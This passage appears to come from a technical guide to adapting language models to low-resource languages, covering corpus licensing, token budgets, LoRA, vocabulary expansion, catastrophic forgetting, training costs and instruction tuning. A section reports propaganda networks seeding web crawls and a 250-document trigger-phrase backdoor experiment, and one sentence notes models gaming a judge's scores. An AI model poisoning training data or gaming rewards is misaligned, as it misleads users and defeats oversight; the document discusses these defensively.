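A public page may still have restrictions on copying. Many sites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, and the cleaned variant of HPLT version 2 includes only documents that comply with it. But robots.txt covers crawling and doesn't transfer copyright. The Armenian team licensed its compilation, left copyright in the articles with the publishers, and offers to remove an article if its owner objects. It also deleted authors' names, though a scan still found 942 email addresses and nearly 9,000 documents with strings that look like phone numbers. Most were contact details for newsrooms and institutions.

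Taking an article down from a dataset doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded, or from a model already trained on it. Asking for permission first is slower but safer, and in a small language a few publishers may hold most of the good text. Permission can also end later. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention JW300, a widely used collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that researchers are no longer allowed to use. For their own dataset, they offered co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents, partly to give communities some ownership of the result.

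### How little it takes to pollute a small web

A few people can publish enough text to make up a noticeable share of a small language's web. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined whether state propaganda has reached the archives on which developers train models. It focuses mainly on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. Common Crawl, one of these archives, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easier to collect.

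Forty thousand pages are almost nothing in English, since each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages. The same number of distinct pages added to the collections in the table above would make up 0.02% of the Italian documents, but 1.1% of the Armenian, 4% of the Somali and 7.9% of the Pashto ones. On one political topic with little other coverage, the share could be much higher. Filters for spam and broken text wouldn't necessarily remove them, because propaganda can be grammatical.

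DFRLab could not show that the Pravda pages have affected any model. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, the largest base model of its generation. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab found that the model could complete an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word from the opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. So presence in the archive doesn't guarantee memorisation, and a model that has memorised an article may not repeat its claims when answering an ordinary question.

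DFRLab expects the damage to be worse in languages other than English, but it didn't measure this. It also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is much easier than changing a model's account of a war.

The risk to small languages is therefore plausible but unproven, and precautions take little effort. A builder who starts from named newspapers avoids most of the problem. One who uses a web crawl can block known propaganda sites and check the largest domains for machine-translated text.

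### Data budgets in tokens

Studies report their data as texts, sentences or gigabytes, so comparing them requires converting everything to tokens. For gigabytes,

tokens = bytes / (bytes per character × characters per token).

The Armenian corpus is a useful guide. It takes up 11 GB, which at two bytes per letter is about 5.5 billion characters. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits this into 3.3 billion tokens (1.7 characters per token), while a tokenizer trained on Armenian produces only 1.15 billion (4.8 characters per token).

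Yamaguchi and colleagues report that two early adaptations of Llama used 12 GB of Tamil text and 20 GB of Chinese text. Both scripts use three bytes per character. The estimates below assume that Tamil tokens are as long as Armenian ones, and that a Chinese token covers one or two characters.

| Training text | Size | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 short Walliserdeutsch texts | | about 5,000 | estimate, 300 per text |
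| 384 Gaelic folktales | 277,000 words | about 550,000 | estimate, two per word |
| 30,000 sentences | 0.01 GB | at most 5 million | published |
| 40,000 Italian articles | | about 40 million | estimate, 1,000 per article |
| Tamil Llama | 12 GB | 0.8 to 2.4 billion | estimate from size |
| Armenian news corpus, 2026 | 11 GB | 3.3 billion | published |
| Chinese Llama | 20 GB | 3 to 7 billion | estimate from size |

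The largest budget is about a million times the smallest. All the digital text in Scottish Gaelic, at 150 million tokens, would fall between the Italian articles and the Tamil corpus in size.

### What each amount buys

A model first learns register, the style and stock phrases of a kind of text. Fifteen texts were enough for a Llama 3 model to reproduce some Walliserdeutsch idioms, though it kept inserting words from other kinds of German. Lamb and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers adapt, on Gaelic folktales. They trained a simple word-sequence model on 48 generated tales and measured how well it predicted 158 real ones. Its perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better, was 604 with tales from the original GPT-4o, 258 with tales from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 100 tales, and 140 with 48 real tales. Fine-tuning also reduced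 the share of words found in neither a Gaelic nor an English dictionary from 2.3% to 1.3%, compared with 0.7% in the real tales.

Fine-tuning on all 384 tales gave a slightly worse perplexity, 274. The set of 100 contained the longest tales and 73% of the words, so the number of documents is a poor measure of the amount of text.

Reliable grammar takes more data, and how much depends on what the base model already knows. Yamaguchi and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on 30,000 sentences per language without changing its vocabulary. This improved 13 of 20 results in translation and summarising, but only 6 of 18 on multiple-choice questions. In translation from English to Swahili, the score for overlap with a reference translation rose from 1 to 12 out of 100, a big improvement that still left the model a very bad translator. Llama 2 had learned very little Swahili before this, and training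 on five million tokens was not enough to make up for it.

Models learn facts last, and training on the wrong mixture of text can reduce their factual knowledge. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a small Gemma 4 model on 10 billion tokens, repeating the Armenian text about twice and adding some English and program code. The original model already preferred grammatical Armenian sentences to ungrammatical ones 98.9% of the time. Training on news raised this to 99.5% but cut the model's reading comprehension score from 62% to 41% and its general knowledge score from 34% to 27%. Making smaller adjustments at each training step recovered about two thirds of the loss in reading comprehension.

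The team then replaced 6% of the mixture with mathematics and science problems in Armenian and English. A model had translated the Armenian problems from English, with numbers and formulas masked to keep them unchanged. A second model solved the translated problems to check that the answers hadn't changed. Two native speakers judged 299 of 300 sampled problems valid. The reading comprehension score rose to 72%, ten points above the original model's, and the general knowledge score returned to about its old level.

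The evidence of improvement was weakest for local knowledge. On a test that includes questions about Armenia, the final model scored 45.6% and the original 41.6%, with a margin of error of about four points on each score. Training on millions of articles produced only this uncertain gain, so a builder who wants accurate answers about local history shouldn't expect to get them by training on a few tens of thousands. A bad actor may not need the model to have this knowledge, because they can put the facts for a false story in the prompt.

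### Does quality beat quantity?

*Bridging the Gap*, by Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence for low-resource languages. They fine-tuned over 400 models using translated multiple-choice questions in 11 African languages. Fine-tuning in a language improved results in that language by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The gain depended heavily on how closely the training material matched the test. Training on college medicine raised scores in clinical knowledge by 17.4 points, but raised scores in a test of common-sense reasoning by only 1.2.

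GPT-4o rated each training question from 1 to 10, and the best third were compared with the worst third to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. In the medical experiment, the better questions gave results 5.4 points higher than the same number of worse ones. Doubling the number of questions from 33 to 66 added 2.3 points. If every doubling added that much, it would take about five times as many of the worse questions to match the better ones.

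This supports choosing data carefully, but it can't show that 5,000 good articles beat 25,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o rated how useful each question would be for raising scores on the target test, so "quality" here includes similarity to the test. The sets were also far too small to teach a language (the college medicine section has only 200 questions), so the models probably learned more about answering medical questions than about Shona or Igbo.

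Experiments with running text have had more mixed results. Penedo and colleagues got their best Swahili model by discarding the almost 65% of documents whose language labels were least certain. But Arakelyan and colleagues found that more varied data can be better even when it is less clean. They trained small models from scratch on different Armenian corpora, using the same amount of computation for each. The model trained on curated news predicted news best, but it predicted Wikipedia text worse than the models trained on web crawls did. Combining the news corpus with a crawl gave the best average performance. The more Russian they added to the training data, the worse the models predicted Armenian.

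Repeating a small corpus during training can improve the model. In the same project, a model with 410 million parameters scored 0.649 bits per byte after one pass through the Armenian text, 0.559 after four and 0.526 after eight (lower is better). Those models started from random weights, so an already trained model may benefit less.

No published number of documents is enough for every language, but a builder can test whether more would help by training on a quarter of the cleaned text, then half, then all of it, and measuring the loss per character on the same unseen pages each time. If the last doubling still lowers the loss noticeably, more text is probably worth collecting. Otherwise, a different kind of text may help more than another thousand news articles.

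## Training the model: weights, vocabulary, forgetting and cost

Continued pretraining keeps the next-token loss of the original pretraining, written here with θ for the model's weights and T for the number of tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

After each batch of text, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient, ∇L) and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

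θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. A builder with a small corpus can take only a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the text repeats too often, so which weights they update matters a lot.

### Which weights to train

Full training, which changes every weight, gives the model the most freedom but takes the most memory. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. At four bytes each, these averages take 24 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters, before counting the weights. Ballore (2026), in *LLiMba*, adapted a model of this size to Sardinian on a single 24 GB consumer graphics card. This was possible only because the optimiser stored the averages in compressed form. The Bashkir experiments in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language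 Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) also ran on a 24 GB card, and did not include full training for generative models above 2.7 billion parameters.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply the numbers passing through each layer. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

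W′ = W + (α/r) A B.

In the notation of *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), if W has m rows and n columns, A is m by r and B is r by n. The rank r is much smaller than m or n, and the constant α controls the size of the correction. One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training changes 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. After training, the builder can permanently add the correction to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

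A third option is to train only the first two and last two layers. The evidence from inside Llama 2 suggests that these layers may do most of the language-specific processing.

The table compares the options for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The memory figures are based on uncompressed Adam averages and two bytes for each weight and each gradient. They exclude the intermediate results that training also has to store.

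| What changes | Numbers trained | Share of the model | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.7 billion | 100% | 81 GB |
| Top two and bottom two layers | 810 million | 12% | 22 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16, on every layer | 40 million | 0.6% | 14 GB |

LoRA's savings can mean that the model learns less than it would with full training. The gap was small in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3 as a language tutor. Full training scored 28.93 for overlap with reference answers, and LoRA scored 28.48. The gap was much larger in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025), which continued pretraining OLMo 2, an open model trained mainly on English, on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Full training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score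 for translation into these languages from 20.1 to 30.7. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, the score was 19.9.

Some of that gap may come from the settings, since the team did not tune each method separately and LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full training is. But learning a language also plausibly takes bigger changes to the model than learning to answer in a certain style. *Soro* (2026) gives this reason for using ranks of 64 and 128 in its Tajik model, well above the 8 or 16 that many projects use. Its developers also expected LoRA to reduce overfitting, because it trains fewer weights that could memorise a small corpus.

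Ballore's results also suggest that high ranks work better, but the runs differed in more than rank. After continued pretraining of all the weights, Ballore tried several methods for the instruction-tuning stage. Translation from English into Sardinian scored 23.6 with LoRA at rank 64, 28.5 with LoRA at rank 256, and 21.0 with full training. The rank-256 run also scaled its correction by α/√r instead of the usual α/r, a factor 16 times as large. The learning rates differed too, and full training had the lowest. It also had the highest loss of the methods with recorded losses, so it may have needed larger steps or more of them.

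A builder with enough memory should therefore try full training on a sample of the text before settling for LoRA. A builder without enough memory can start with a LoRA rank above 16 and check that the loss on unseen text is falling.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

None of these methods lowers a language's fertility. Vocabulary expansion does, by adding frequent words and pieces of words as new tokens. Developers with gigabytes of text have often added thousands of them; Chinese Llama gained 17,953. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether expansion also works with 30,000 sentences, which come to at most 5 million tokens. Their procedure was as follows:

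1. Train an auxiliary tokenizer on the 30,000 sentences, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.
2. Pick the most frequent of those tokens that the model doesn't already have. The default was 100.
3. Add a row for each new token to the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and to the output layer, which scores every token as a candidate for the next one. In Llama 2 each row holds 4,096 numbers.
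4. Fill the new rows with starting values.
5. Continue pretraining on the same sentences so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

The starting values in step 4 can be random numbers with the same average and spread as the existing rows. The model then has to learn what each new token means entirely from the text. This is not much of a problem with billions of tokens, but a small corpus may contain too few examples of each new token.

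The alternative is to build each new row from existing ones. The simplest version splits the new token with the old tokenizer and averages the pieces' rows, but this can pick the wrong pieces. Suppose the old tokenizer splits "cup" into "c" and "up", while the new one splits it into "cu" and "p". Splitting "cu" on its own gives "c" and "u", but the old model never used "u" when it processed "cup". A method called Align instead runs both tokenizers on the training sentences, records which old pieces correspond to each occurrence of the new token, and gives more frequent matches more weight.

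The team tried five kinds of starting value on Llama 2 in ten languages: Arabic, Burmese, German, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Sinhala, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They tested each kind on translation and summarising in every language, which gave 20 results per kind. Align did better than the original model in 12 of the 20, and random values did better in 10. A more elaborate method, which first trained separate word embeddings on the small corpus, did better in only 7, probably because the corpus had too little text to train those embeddings well.

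The difference between Align and random values was larger on Llama 3, which the team tested only in Burmese, Sinhala and Telugu. Translation into Telugu scored 31 out of 100 with Align and 13 with random values. On Gemma 2, tested in the same three languages, random values did slightly better in Telugu, at 35 against 32. Building the rows from existing pieces is still the safer choice, since it takes almost no extra effort, but its advantage depends on the base model. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (Zheng, 2026) also found a modest benefit in mBERT, an older type of model, where starting values based on bilingual dictionaries beat random ones by 2.6% at finding names in text and 0.5% at identifying parts of speech.

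Long training sequences did worse because they allowed fewer updates. The team processed eight sequences per update and went through the text twice, so five million tokens allow at most about 610 updates in sequences of 2,048 tokens, compared with about 2,440 in sequences of 512. The shorter sequences raised some scores by as much as nine points, but they give the model no practice with longer passages in the new language.

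The team found that training four layers beat training the "full model", but no run in the comparison changed all the weights. "Full model" means LoRA on every layer at rank 8, which trains about 20 million numbers besides the embeddings and output layer. Training four layers outright changes about 40 times as many. It raised the Burmese translation score from 4 points to 14 with the same objective and sequence length, so the different objective the team also tried can't explain the gain. A lower risk of overfitting can't explain it either, because the four-layer run had more trainable weights, not fewer. The team's explanation is that the LoRA models were underfitted, meaning they hadn't learned enough from the text, and that concentrating the training on the layers closest to the language made better use of that text.

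Together, these choices made expanding the vocabulary workable, but not better than leaving it alone. The table shows the results for Telugu. Reading comprehension is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and speed is measured on writing summaries.

| Model | Translation into Telugu | Reading in Telugu | Reading in English | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 24 | 51% | 88% | 1 |
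| Llama 3, trained without new tokens | 30 | 42% | 87% | about 1 |
| Llama 3, trained with 100 new tokens | 31 | 38% | 78% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2, original | 31 | 74% | 91% | 1 |
| Gemma 2, trained without new tokens | 43 | 71% | 90% | about 1 |
| Gemma 2, trained with 100 new tokens | 32 | 59% | 84% | 1.1 |

Expanding the vocabulary made Llama 3 more than three times as fast at generating Telugu and kept the improvement in translation, but lowered its English reading score by ten points. Expansion was not worthwhile for Gemma 2, which lost most of the improvement in translation and became only 10% faster. It used relatively few of the new tokens when writing Telugu, so its text was not much shorter in tokens.

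The team tried adding between 50 and 5,000 new tokens. The gain in speed levelled off at about 1,000, and the quality of the writing generally fell as the number grew. A larger vocabulary shortens the training text and spreads it over more new tokens, so the model gets less practice with each. The team suggests starting with 100 new tokens for summarising and 500 to 1,000 for translation. Replacing the whole vocabulary with a new one of 32,000 tokens failed badly, with translation scores between 0 and 6.

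Expanding the vocabulary is therefore worth considering when the base model splits the language into many fragments and the builder expects to generate a lot of text. The 3.5-fold speed-up that Llama 3 achieved would cut the bill for writing 10,000 articles in Burmese from the $756 in the earlier example to about $215. The gain was at most a few percent for German, which Llama 2 already handles efficiently, and only about a quarter for Swahili. When speed doesn't matter, Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend continued pretraining with the original vocabulary.

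### How overfitting and forgetting show themselves

A model overfits when it memorises the training articles instead of learning from them. The training loss keeps falling, but the loss on unseen text levels off and then rises. The remedy is to save the model at intervals and keep the version with the lowest loss on unseen text. If that loss is still falling when training ends, the model is underfitted and could benefit from more updates.

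A builder who checks only the loss can miss serious factual errors. Ballore's instruction-tuned Sardinian models showed no sign of overfitting, and one trained with DoRA, another LoRA variant, had a lower loss on unseen text than the fully trained one (0.98 against 1.11). Yet the DoRA model wrote that *cantu a tenore*, a Sardinian tradition of singing in four voices, had received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, even though the training data contained correct information about the tradition. Ballore ran each method once and compared the results on eleven prompts, which is too little to rank the methods.

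Detecting catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities, requires testing skills that the new text doesn't exercise, such as English, mathematics and programming, because the forgetting doesn't show in the target-language loss. When Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller OLMo 2 model, the share of programming tasks it solved fell from 44.5% to an average of 22%, and to 13% after training on Hausa. Its accuracy at following precisely worded English instructions fell from 67.5% to 45.6%.

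Another symptom is mixing languages. One Igbo-trained model, asked in English how to look after a wooden table, replied in a mix of English and Igbo. Under two existing methods meant to limit forgetting, 6.4% and 16.9% of the adapted models' answers to English questions mixed languages or were not in English. Before adaptation, English-centred models make the opposite error and slip into English.

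Smaller training sets do less damage to a model's existing abilities. Full training on 20 million tokens of Igbo, instead of 200 million, reduced instruction-following accuracy only to 64.5%, although mathematics accuracy still fell from 79.6% to 68.5%. Training on the 5 million tokens in the vocabulary experiments lowered scores in English reading comprehension and general knowledge by at most two points, as long as the team added no new tokens to the vocabulary.

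How much forgetting matters depends on what the model is for. An assistant needs the reasoning and instruction-following abilities that came from English training, but a model used only to generate Italian news articles can still do so after losing its ability to program.

### Remedies for forgetting

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing text like the original training data into the new text. The original data is often unavailable, but substitutes can work. Ballore added 2.4 million tokens from the Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan Wikipedias to 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian, partly to keep the model from mixing up Sardinian and Italian. Ballore did not train a model without the extra text for comparison, so its effect is unknown. Han, Song and Park (2026) made this comparison in *A Deafening Silence*, where they trained small models on Korean. Replay that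 made up 1% of the training text reduced forgetting by 28% in one model and 38% in another.

Builders can also merge the adapted model with the original after training, for example by averaging their weights. The Soro developers did this with their Tajik models and the original Gemma 3. Yamaguchi and colleagues repaired their expanded Gemma 2 models by merging them with Google's instruction-tuned version and copying over some of its special tokens. Burmese reading comprehension, which had dropped from 67% to 32%, recovered to 64%. English reading comprehension reached 93%, above the original base model's 91%, so some of the recovery probably comes from abilities that Google's instruction tuning added. Merging with an instruction-tuned version is possible only if the developer has released one.

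Source-shielded updates try to prevent the damage in the first place, by freezing the weights on which the model's existing abilities depend most. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues run 500 English instruction examples through the model and give each weight a score:

sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖.

Here θᵢⱼ is the weight in row i and column j of a matrix, and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how strong the signal entering that column is across the examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input signal is strong. The method adds up the scores in each column and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. It then trains the rest of the model on the new language, including all of the input embeddings and the output layer.

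After training on 200 million tokens, the shielded models lost 3.4% (7 billion parameters) and 2.8% (13 billion) of their performance on English tasks, compared with 20.3% and 22.3% under full training. They learned the new languages about as well as the fully trained models did. In translation into those languages, the smaller shielded model scored 31.0 and its fully trained counterpart 30.7. On chat and instruction tests, freezing random columns led to a loss of 18.2%, compared with 5.9% for freezing the high-scoring ones. For calculating the column scores, a public set of instructions worked as well as OLMo's own, so a builder doesn't need the original developer's data. The team recommends freezing less than 40% of the columns if the new language matters most and at least 60% if the old abilities do.

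The third approach starts from a more specific account of where forgetting happens. Han and colleagues trained models repeatedly on 40 million tokens of Korean, each time freezing a different group of weights, and measured how much the loss on English text and code rose. In five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the least active part of the output layer prevented 31–51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. This part is mainly the rows for tokens that hardly ever occur in the Korean text. Freezing the corresponding part of the input embeddings made almost no difference.

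The explanation lies in the loss function. The output layer has a row wₜ for each token t. If h is the model's internal summary of the text so far and y is the token that actually comes next, the gradient for that row is

∂L/∂wₜ = (pₜ − 1) h if t = y, and pₜ h otherwise.

A token that appears in the text is sometimes pushed up and sometimes down. One that never appears, such as an English word missing from the Korean corpus, is pushed down at every position. Each push is tiny, because the model already gives the word a very low probability. But Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size:

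step = η × m / (√v + ε),

where m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient always points the same way, m and √v are about equal in size, and the step is close to the full learning rate however small the gradient is. With a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of η. After thousands of such steps the model has become much less likely to produce the word, although no text ever gave it a reason to.

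To reduce the forgetting, Han and colleagues raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. In the same example, the step shrinks to 0.05% of η, while rows with large gradients continue to learn. In seven models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, this change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without any consistent loss in learning Korean. Combined with 1% replay, it removed 80% in one model and 74% in another. Attempts to repair the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the builder has to change ε before training.

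The finding also suggests a way to estimate the risk in advance. After tokenizing a sample of English text and the new corpus, one can calculate the share of positions in the English sample whose token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For one of the models, comparable shares were 34% for a mathematics corpus, 56% for program code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. A rise of 0.66 means that the model's probability for the correct token roughly halved on average. The share predicts the order of these rises but not their size. It still suggests that training on a language with its own script, such as Amharic, puts English at more risk than training on Italian, which shares many word pieces with English.

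It may also help explain why expanding the vocabulary for Burmese, Sinhala and Telugu harmed English performance so much, because expansion requires training the output layer, which LoRA normally leaves frozen. When Han and colleagues made that layer trainable in a LoRA run at the same learning rate, forgetting increased 23-fold, but they did not test models with added tokens.

The evidence does not show that this is a complete cure. The experiments that located the forgetting used small models and mostly measured loss, not task performance. One of the seven models gave erratic results, with little benefit in two of six repeated runs. When the new text used familiar vocabulary, as in fine-tuning on English instructions, most of the forgetting was elsewhere in the model and the fix helped much less. Source-shielded updates also preserved most English abilities while leaving the output layer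 free to change, so the layers below it must account for much of the damage. The two methods act on different parts of the model and could in principle be combined.

### What the Italian run cost

In the Italian experiment, Puccetti and colleagues used the plain update rule from the start of this section instead of Adam. For the 65-billion-parameter Llama, Adam's running averages alone would have taken about 520 GB of memory, and their 32 Nvidia V100 processors had 16 GB each, or 512 GB in total. The plain rule usually learns less efficiently than Adam, but its steps are proportional to the gradient, so it should do little of the damage to unused words that Han and colleagues describe.

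They joined the articles together, cut them into sequences of 128 tokens and trained on 120,000 samples. If each sample was one sequence, the model was trained on

120,000 × 128 = 15.4 million tokens.

Llama 65B's pretraining used 1.4 trillion tokens, so the Italian training added roughly a hundred-thousandth to that total. At 128 samples per update, the Italian run took about 940 updates. If the 40,000 articles average 1,000 tokens each, as estimated earlier, the run would have covered well under half of their text.

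Each sample may instead have been a whole article, since Puccetti and colleagues describe three passes of 40,000 samples, the same as the number of articles. In that case the total was nearer 120 million tokens, still less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining. Either way, the run was very small for what it achieved. Eight of 50 passages checked from the original Llama models switched from Italian to English partway through, compared with none of 50 from the fine-tuned models.

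Training took about three days, or 32 × 72 ≈ 2,300 processor-hours. Yet the estimate of $100 for repeating a run, at $15 an hour for eight A100 processors, allows only 53. A rough calculation shows which is closer to what the job requires. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 15.4 million tokens need

6 × 65 billion × 15.4 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that rate, the training takes 13 processor-hours, or about 104 if the run used 120 million tokens. The estimate of 53 hours, which includes generating text, falls between these figures and looks reasonable.

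The older hardware accounts for only a factor of 2.5 in the 43-fold difference, since a V100's top speed is about 40% of an A100's. Most of the rest probably comes from splitting a very large model across many small memories and processing two sequences at a time, which left the processors waiting for data much of the time. Puccetti and colleagues also don't specify whether the $100 refers to the 65-billion-parameter model or the 7-billion-parameter one, which would need about a ninth of the computation.

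Prices have fallen since then. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an A100 at $1.35 an hour on one rental service in October 2026, compared with the $1.88 implied by the Italian estimate. The table applies these prices to the Italian run and to the continued pretraining of Ballore's Sardinian model, which took 5.5 hours on one consumer card.

| Run | Processor-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
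|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, replication estimate at 2024 price | 53 | $1.88 | $100 |
| Italian, replication estimate at 2026 price | 53 | $1.35 | $72 |
| Italian, hours actually used, at 2026 A100 price | 2,300 | $1.35 | $3,100 |
| Sardinian, at 2026 A100 price | 5.5 | $1.35 | $7 |

Renting a newer processor makes little difference to the total cost. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at about twice that of an A100. If the H100 did the work in half the time, the Italian run would cost $73.

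These costs are for a single successful run, and finding a good learning rate usually takes several attempts. Even 20 runs at $72 each would cost about $1,440. A builder who first has to collect, clean and check the articles will probably spend more on that work than on training.

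## Teaching the model to follow instructions without losing fluency

Continued pretraining improves a model's writing but doesn't teach it to answer requests, because nothing in a corpus of news articles marks one line as a request and the next as its answer. The data for instruction tuning has such markers. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually covers only the tokens of the answer y and not those of the request x:

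L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The model therefore learns the wording of the answers along with the habit of answering. Developers working in English can use answers written by people or by a strong model. Few other languages have such collections, so developers usually machine-translate an English one. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, translated Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written instructions and answers, into eight languages. They acknowledge that translation introduces errors, makes the answers less fluent and can change the task itself. For example, if an exercise asks the model to correct a faulty sentence, the translation system may correct it first.

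### How translated answers damage fluency

Translationese can be grammatical. "Låt oss ta en titt" copies the English "let us take a look" word for word, where a Swede would more naturally say "Kom så kollar vi" ("come, then we check"). *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) took pairs like this from a book about English-influenced Swedish and counted how often a model gave the natural version the lower perplexity. Other tests paired real idioms with altered ones, and correct sentences with copies that had a word missing or two words swapped. Guessing would score 50% on each test.

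Kunz tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text, and a 135-million-parameter English model that Kunz trained on 25 billion tokens of Swedish. The table shows their scores before and after instruction tuning on machine-translated data.

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 135M, before | 135M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over faulty grammar | 98.6% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
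| Real over altered idioms | 94.1% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 68.4% |
| Natural Swedish over translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% | 69.4% | 50.0% |

Grammar barely changed, but the smaller model lost all its ability to tell natural Swedish from translationese. In the small models, most of the loss came early in the tuning, so using less translated data may not help much. The larger model had taken longer to learn this distinction than anything else Kunz tested.

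For the small models, Kunz told the translating model to write natural, idiomatic Swedish, and found little obvious translationese in a sample of 20 conversations, so a quick check of the training data would not have revealed the problem.

The translationese test is small. The larger model was scored on 134 pairs, and the number it got right fell from 110 to 80. Kunz also had no comparison model tuned on answers by Swedish writers, so some of the loss may come from the formal style of assistant answers in general. Kunz thinks both translationese and this formal style contribute. To reduce the loss, Kunz suggests a lower learning rate or mixing in idiomatic Swedish text, but did not test either.

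### Learning from the model's own answers

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, avoid the problem by never training the model to produce translated text. Their method has three stages:

1. Continue pretraining on native text until the model writes the language fluently. They started from NorMistral 11B, an existing model that had already been through this stage in Norwegian.
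2. Train the model once through 1,000 carefully chosen English conversations. This takes only 31 updates and teaches the model to answer requests in a chat format.
3. Give the model requests in Norwegian, let it write its own answers, and use reinforcement learning to make the better answers more probable.

The requests in the third stage came from No Robots, a set of about 10,000 English requests with human-written answers. The team machine-translated the requests, but the model only reads them and does not learn to write them. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 requests. A second model compared each answer with the human-written English one and scored it from 1 to 10 for correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. An English answer to a Norwegian request could score at most 2.

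The training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

Here π_θ is the model in training, y is an answer it writes to request x, r is the judge's score, and E is the average over requests and answers. The second term is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, a fixed copy of the starting model. At each position in an answer, the drift is

KL = Σ π_θ(w) log(π_θ(w) / π_ref(w)),

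summed over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the starting model was evenly split between two words and the trained model favours one of them 90% to 10%, the drift at that position is 0.37. The weight β was only 0.01, so the penalty allows gradual change. Its main purpose is to keep the model from discovering odd answers that earn high scores without being good.

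To turn scores into updates, the program compares each answer with the other seven answers to the same request:

A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores).

If four answers score 7 and four score 5, A is about 1 for the better answers and about −1 for the others. The update makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the others less probable.

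A judge with poor Norwegian can train a model that writes it well, because reinforcement learning can only make the model more likely to write things it has already written. An unnatural phrase with a probability of one in a thousand will seldom appear in eight answers, so the judge seldom has a chance to reward it and mostly chooses between fluent answers on content. For the same reason, this kind of training can preserve fluency but can't teach it to a model that lacks it. In ordinary training on translated answers, by contrast, unnatural phrases get some of the strongest updates, because the loss is highest at the words that a fluent model finds least likely.

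### What the Norwegian readers found

Samuel and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. One was the same Norwegian model trained directly on translated No Robots answers. The other was the developer's instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, a multilingual but English-focused model. Mistral Nemo was also the judge in the third stage, so the trained model cannot have picked up its fluency from a fluent judge.

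Five native speakers, all master's students in computer science or language technology, each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing 300 pairs of answers to 100 Norwegian requests. They were told to choose the more fluent answer or call the two equal, and to ignore factual accuracy and usefulness. The reinforcement-learning model won 67.5% of comparisons with the model trained on translations and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo, the model that had judged its answers during training.

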